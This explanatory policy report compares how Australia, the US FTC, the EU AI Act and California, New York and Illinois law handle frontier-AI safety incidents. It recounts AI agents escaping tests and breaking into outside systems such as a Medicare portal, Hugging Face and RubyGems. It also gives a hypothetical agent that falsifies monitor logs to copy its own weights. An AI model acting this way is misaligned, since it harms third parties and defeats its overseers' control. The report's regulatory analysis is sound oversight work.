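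The dispute matters to governments because evaluators such as METR are among the few outsiders who see anything of a developer's internal models. If staff can tell an evaluator only what managers have approved, the evaluator's independence is less useful. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unrepaired flaws and security details confidential, and it could do so with a written agreement on what named staff may discuss without asking first. Because METR is a private organisation, laws that protect employees who report to public authorities may not protect those who talk to METR.

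### What governments did next

The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. On 10 November it announced plans for a regulator and mandatory duties on AI companies. It expects to introduce legislation in early 2027, so for now OpenAI has no new obligations in Australia.

The Medicare dates suggest that such a law needs more than a reporting deadline. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would shorten the 29 days after discovery, but not the 54 days before it. To shorten those, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records. OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it still had logs from June. The law should also name an office that receives reports at any hour, so that the next company doesn't have to guess at an email address.

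Its scope will also matter. The agent that broke into the portal was an internal model that no Australian customer could use, so duties that apply only to products on sale might not cover it. Like Britain, Australia has more leverage over what an American company sells locally than over what it does in the United States.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its existing powers to seek information from AI companies. CBS News reported in mid-October that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry, begun in the summer, into possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

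OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood would study, which incidents to put on its page and when to contact Australia. With a subpoena, the FTC can choose its own questions, such as what staff wrote on 27 June when they decided that the test could continue, or which executives knew about the wiki and when. The staff messages are better evidence than a report prepared for publication because employees wrote them before they knew that anyone outside the company would read them. If a company refuses to hand over such messages, the agency can go to court, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution.

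The FTC's powers are a poor substitute for a duty to report, however. The agency investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can more easily pursue a company that misled customers about its safeguards than one that was honest about a dangerous model. It also has to know enough about a problem to ask about it. Its inquiry began in the summer, and a subpoena about Hugging Face might not have uncovered a breach in Canberra that OpenAI had not yet found. Anthropic has also warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

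Without the emails Australia released, the public would probably not know that OpenAI's warning went unread for a day and a half, or how long it took to reach the Prime Minister's office. The emails show the government's delays in far more detail than the company's. A regulator with the power to demand OpenAI's internal messages could find out who knew about the Medicare breach between 12 August and 10 September, and why none of them alerted the government.

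## The European Union: duties to notify, document and report

The European Union already has laws that place duties on AI companies like those Australia is still drafting. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission about each one, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

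Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, including the results of its evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation under the European Commission's *Article 53* (official text as of 27 July 2026). Open-source models are exempt, except for the most powerful ones. Heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk".

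### The computing threshold and the first notice

Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission gives the example of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons.

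A regulator can't easily measure any of this in a model that is still in training, so the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Engineers estimate the figure with a short formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

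Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the six.

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens:

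$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

Training the model would use 3.6 times the threshold amount of computing power, and would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. But the company should notify the Commission before then. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they know before training is complete that a model will qualify. In this example, the company would know once it had settled the plan and reserved the chips.

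The same formula shows why the threshold is a rough guide. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative computation, including later training meant to improve the model before release. If the company spent another 7 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, the total would reach 1.06 × 10²⁵ and the company would have to notify the Commission.

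A developer can argue in its notice that its model does not present systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not have to describe what the model can do. It gives officials an early sign that a powerful model is coming, but they need the later documents to find out whether the model can break into networks.

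### What the developer must do about the risks

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, the second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

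Article 55 states these duties broadly, without specifying how many tests a company must run or when it must send the results. The Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. CSET called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

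*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main documents. The first is the safety framework, in which a company that signs the Code must state how much risk it will accept and who is responsible. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

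The second document, the model report, describes a particular model's abilities and tendencies, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a reported failure looks real, which they can't do with California's quarterly summaries.

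The AI Office must receive the model report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. For its most capable models on the market, it must generally send an updated report at least every six months.

Under the Code, companies must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company must use qualified outside evaluators as well as its own staff to test for these risks. It can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can test a frontier model's ability to design a pathogen, and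 several of them already work for the developers.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

For general-purpose models, the Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The two-day and five-day limits for these models come from the Code, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes them to the Act. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

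| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days. The early deadlines are short, but they would not have reduced the weeks it took OpenAI to notice the Medicare breach.

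The definition of a serious incident causes more problems than the deadlines. Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which this list does not mention. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and copies some files, whether it has done serious harm to property depends on what a court thinks the files were worth.

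OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones.

Two other cases suggest that they were right to worry. On 11 September 2026, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit the flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki either.

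Euractiv thought OpenAI might be interpreting "serious" fairly narrowly. That interpretation is defensible for the wiki, where the agents mostly left messages on a dormant site. It is harder to defend for RubyGems if the researchers are right, because a successful attack on a software registry can reach everyone who installs a package from it. Outsiders discovered both incidents, so the Commission, like the public, relied on them to learn what had happened.

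### Who signed the Code, and what refusal changes

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta still has to comply with the Act, as does xAI on transparency and copyright. The Commission accepts the Code as a way of showing compliance until European standards replace it. Under *Article 55*, a company that has not signed must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission warned that such companies might receive more requests for information and access.

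Meta's refusal to sign also complicates officials' work. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report on a cybersecurity breach within five days, but with Meta the office would have to argue about what delay is "undue". It would also have to compare signatories' model reports, which follow a familiar format, with whatever Meta chose to send.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code itself, even if the company has signed the Code. It must, however, consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. A company that promised to report within five days and took five weeks would also find it harder to argue that it had reported promptly.

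### How the Act protects trade secrets

An unredacted model report would be very useful to a competitor. When Google signed the Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said requirements that exposed trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe.

The Act deals with this by separating what officials see from what the public sees. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must secure it against intrusion and delete it once they no longer need it. Articles 53 and 55 apply these rules to everything developers hand over. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks, but can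 leave out sensitive material.

Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements. This could become one of the more useful provisions, because a warning given to the Commission could reach the British or Australian government without the company having to decide separately whether to tell each one. But the exchange is optional, so a regulator abroad can't demand it.

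These protections cover disclosure but not theft. The AI Office will hold a growing collection of documents about how frontier models work and where their safeguards fail. Foreign intelligence services would want these documents, so companies have a reasonable interest in how well the office secures them.

### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

Before August 2026, the AI Office could ask companies for information but not compel them to answer. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office is meant to use its new powers in stages, starting with requests for documents. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It can request access through the interface that customers use or by other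 technical means, including the source code.

If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. The last two steps, according to the law firm WSGR, are to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies for ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

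The Commission alone enforces these rules, so a company does not face 27 national regulators with different views of its model. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. With so few people, the AI Office will often have to judge a company's tests instead of repeating them.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In the new requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had already prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.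 The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission's tone had sharpened by 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order." He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously said this in public about specific incidents.

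OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about their agents' break-ins. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

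The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns a danger that has not yet produced an incident, so a company would have little reason to raise it in an incident report.

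On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced any fine or restriction on a frontier model under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, but the companies released several new models in that time.

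### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The investigations may depend on an exemption in the Act. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so lawyers doubted in October that the Act covered the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether it did.

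The Commission can reasonably answer that some duties apply before release. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. The notice about computing power is also due before then. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) made this argument well before the incidents, noting that many of the duties concern the development of models intended for the market. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

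The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned to keep its agents offline, even though the break-in at Hugging Face reached outside systems. The Commission would probably do better to rely on Article 55.

Its case is strongest when a company later sells the same model in Europe, because the company must then show that it assessed the model's risks properly. The case is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. The most worrying agents of 2026 were internal, so a court ruling in the companies' favour would leave a large gap.

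### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of a legal right

Claude Mythos Preview shows how late European officials could learn about a dangerous model even if every company obeyed the law. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, 117 days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. Until August, EU officials could access the model only with Anthropic's consent. UK AISI also depends on consent, but it was already testing the model in April.

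The new powers would not have fully solved the problem. The most informative document, the model report, is due when a model goes on the EU market. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because it was dangerous. A company that withholds a model for safety reasons can therefore also postpone its deadline for describing the danger to the AI Office.

However, Anthropic did give some partner companies early access. Under the Act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts as putting it on the market, even if it is free and goes to few customers. If one of those partners used Mythos Preview in Europe, Anthropic would probably have owed the AI Office a report. The argument for that duty would be much weaker if Anthropic limited access to partners' teams in the United States.

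It is also unclear when the Act covers a model used only inside a company. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempt a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose a developer used an unreleased model to write the code for a chatbot that it sells in Europe. The AI Office could argue that the model had become essential to the chatbot, the company could reply that it was just a tool for its engineers, and no court has settled the question.

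Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That may be true for a model that a company plans to sell in the EU. If it has no such plans, the AI Office would have to persuade the company, or a court, that the Act applied.

US government orders can also block European officials' access to a model. While the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic would have had to break that order to give access to an official in Brussels, even one with a valid right to it under European law. The AI Office could have fined Anthropic for refusing if its powers had already been in force, but a fine would not have given it information about what the model could do.

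In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reported. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Verification would help with models the AI Office knows about. To learn about the others in time, the EU would need to require the first model report earlier, for example on the day a company starts using a model above the threshold for its own work. American developers would object, with some justification, that Europe was regulating their laboratories. But Europeans were exposed to Mythos Preview's abilities whether or not Anthropic sold it to them, because they use the same operating systems and browsers.

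### Industry's objections and the Commission's replies

Companies say that the rules are vague and burdensome. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* finds that the Code imposes extensive obligations that may conflict with companies' existing compliance arrangements, and that it does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. DLA Piper also describes broad criticism of the terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The complaint about incidents is fair, but OpenAI's decisions about RubyGems and the wiki show that vague rules can also suit a company, because it can report less and blame the wording.

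The Commission has tried to make reporting easier and less frightening by providing a template for incident reports and an assurance that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The assurance may not comfort a company's lawyers much, since a report can still contain the facts that the Commission needs to open an investigation. A promise of lower fines for prompt reports would give companies a stronger reason to file.

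Google complained that other interests "heavily outweighed" model developers in the drafting of the Code. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, they found that nearly half of the organisations invited to workshops for model providers were American companies, while about 350 others had less opportunity to participate. The workshops were intended for developers, so their strong presence is not surprising, but few other participants had such direct access to the drafters.

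In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused at the time but later proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. The duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, for example, now applies from December 2027.

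The 2026 amendments left the duties on frontier models largely unchanged. Article 53 has the same wording as in 2024, and the two-week limit for notifying the European Commission remains. Companies had a year to comply before enforcement began, and the Commission says most of the relevant ones have signed the Code.

The US government objects more broadly to European-style regulation of AI. Virkkunen replied in September that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). In October she said that the existing Act was adequate for rogue agents (The News International, 2026, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*). She may be right about the Act's powers, but the dispute over the research exemption makes it too early to be so confident about its scope.

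### The joint statement of September 2026

Virkkunen has acknowledged that Europe cannot deal with these incidents alone. She said in November that they often cross borders and are likely to recur. The EU is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter to EU leaders also asked them to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed.

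On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI. Such a statement can show developers that governments share a concern, but it neither gives regulators the right to see a model report nor obliges companies to send one. An official outside the EU who wants to know what is in a report to the AI Office must still ask the developer or hope the Commission chooses to share it under Article 78.

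## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state has more direct power over them than the EU does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 1 January 2027. SB 53 explicitly covers the risks of models that a company uses only in-house, which the EU's rules may not cover.

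### Who is covered and what they must publish

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and both count operations used in later training. The EU's rules would cover a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but California's would apply only if the model were trained with nearly three times as much computing power.

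Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Besides thresholds and safeguards, the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

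Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Under the Act, making a model available to any third party for use counts as deployment, but lending it to a tester does not. A company that gives a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would therefore probably have to publish a report if the model is above the threshold.

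The companies decide what their frameworks promise. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer violates the law if it doesn't keep a promise it has published. The state can therefore enforce definite promises, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

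### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report depends partly on the definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

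A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

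Suppose a company's internal coding agent detects that a monitor will stop it from copying files to an outside server. The agent falsifies the monitor's logs, and engineers later find that it has copied part of its own weights. This is probably a critical safety incident even though no one is hurt, because the agent deceived its developer during ordinary work and came closer to escaping control.

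Suppose criminals steal a frontier model's weights, remove its safeguards and use it to take $300 million from banks. SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state anything. The theft of the weights does not qualify because no one is physically injured, and the loss is below the $1 billion threshold. In Europe, a company that had signed the Code of Practice would have five days to report the theft of the weights.

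Deception is the only item on the list that covers near misses. The other three require harm, so the definition usually wouldn't cover a model breaking out of its sandbox through an unguarded opening without deceiving or injuring anyone.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

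### Who receives the reports

Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, runs the reporting portal. The public can also use the portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

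The public cannot obtain any of this through the state's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The Act does not mention foreign governments, so if a report concerned a system in Australia, Australian officials would probably have to wait for the US federal government or the company to tell them.

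Companies may black out sensitive parts of the documents they publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 partly addresses the limits of whistleblower law that AI employees described in their open letter. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety can now report it, even if the company has broken no law. They can take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it.

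Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it a monthly update. Directors and officers see the reports at least once a quarter, except those in which an employee accuses them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company has to meet a demanding standard: it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

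The main weakness of these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, since other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But an engineer on a product team may be just as likely as a colleague on the safety team to notice a danger that breaks no law, and has much less protection when reporting it.

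METR and other private evaluators are not on the list of recipients for protected disclosures, so a safety researcher who wants to warn one of them would be safer warning the Attorney General instead.

### The argument for "trust but verify"

The ideas behind SB 53 come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the Governor commissioned. The report based its principles on "trust but verify". A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, set out the argument in more detail.

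AI changes so quickly that a legislature that acts before it has good evidence may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. One answer is a law that produces evidence for later laws. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

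California's SB 53 is much better at collecting information from developers than at verifying it. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the Act gives it no right to test a model. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but first needs some reason to suspect that the statement is false, which in practice may have to come from an employee, an outside researcher or an accident.

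Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much too fast for any annual review to keep up.

They say that early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to triage incident information will shape how California manages these risks for years. Triage means deciding which reports need action today, which need investigation and which only need recording. The Act requires a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the event involved internal use. It doesn't require the model's name, the systems the model reached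 or whether it is still running. Officials would need all three to decide whom to call, so it would help if Cal OES asked for them on its form.

### California's first year

On 10 August 2026, two Assembly committees questioned Jonathan Snow, Cal OES deputy director for homeland security. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow confirmed that the portal was running. When asked whether it had received any reports, he described the state's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

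Snow acknowledged that California knew about the recent break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. He said OpenAI's case had not met the law's threshold but did not specify whether he meant the model's computing power or the harm it did. Cal-CSIC had since briefed developers on their obligations and was writing procedures for responding to reports.

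Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a serious cyberattack that cost less than $1 billion. She thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the law would produce. She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying, since no model had met the threshold when the law passed.

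That uncertainty arises partly because the Act does not require developers to notify California when a model crosses 10²⁶ operations, as the EU does at its lower threshold. Officials therefore can't easily tell whether a company has nothing to report or thinks the law does not apply to it. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the committees that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lowered. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

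Two weeks after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier sponsored a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers it a mistake to have left such incidents out of SB 53.

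Newsom has moved some way towards the bill he vetoed. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules, including a "kill switch" for AI systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Two months later his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). For now these are plans, and companies' duties are still those in SB 53.

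California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more active than Cal OES. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

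The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on the Act's definition of an incident, so the state can use it to pursue harm that companies did not have to report. The allegations are unproven, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 yet.

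California has not yet told the public what reports it has received. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. If only two or three incidents qualify, officials may struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved.

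### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a tougher bill than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing it with SB 53's text almost word for word, and legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

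New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold as California's law and applies to developers that make their models available in New York. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are exempt, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The biggest change for a company's incident team is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules.

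That office could help New York avoid two of the problems in California. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the state and renew them every two years, so New York will at least know which companies consider themselves covered. The department may also consider further reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York could therefore ask for more information without passing another law.

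Illinois went further on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. An earlier version of New York's bill would also have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

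| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
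| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Higher for repeat violations |

In Illinois, companies must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The duties to disclose to the state and protect whistleblowers start in 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

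The audits should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing results. But an auditor who checks compliance will mostly ask whether the company did what it promised, not whether the promise was good enough. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial audits, and the auditor may want to be hired again next year.

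### Objections to the state laws

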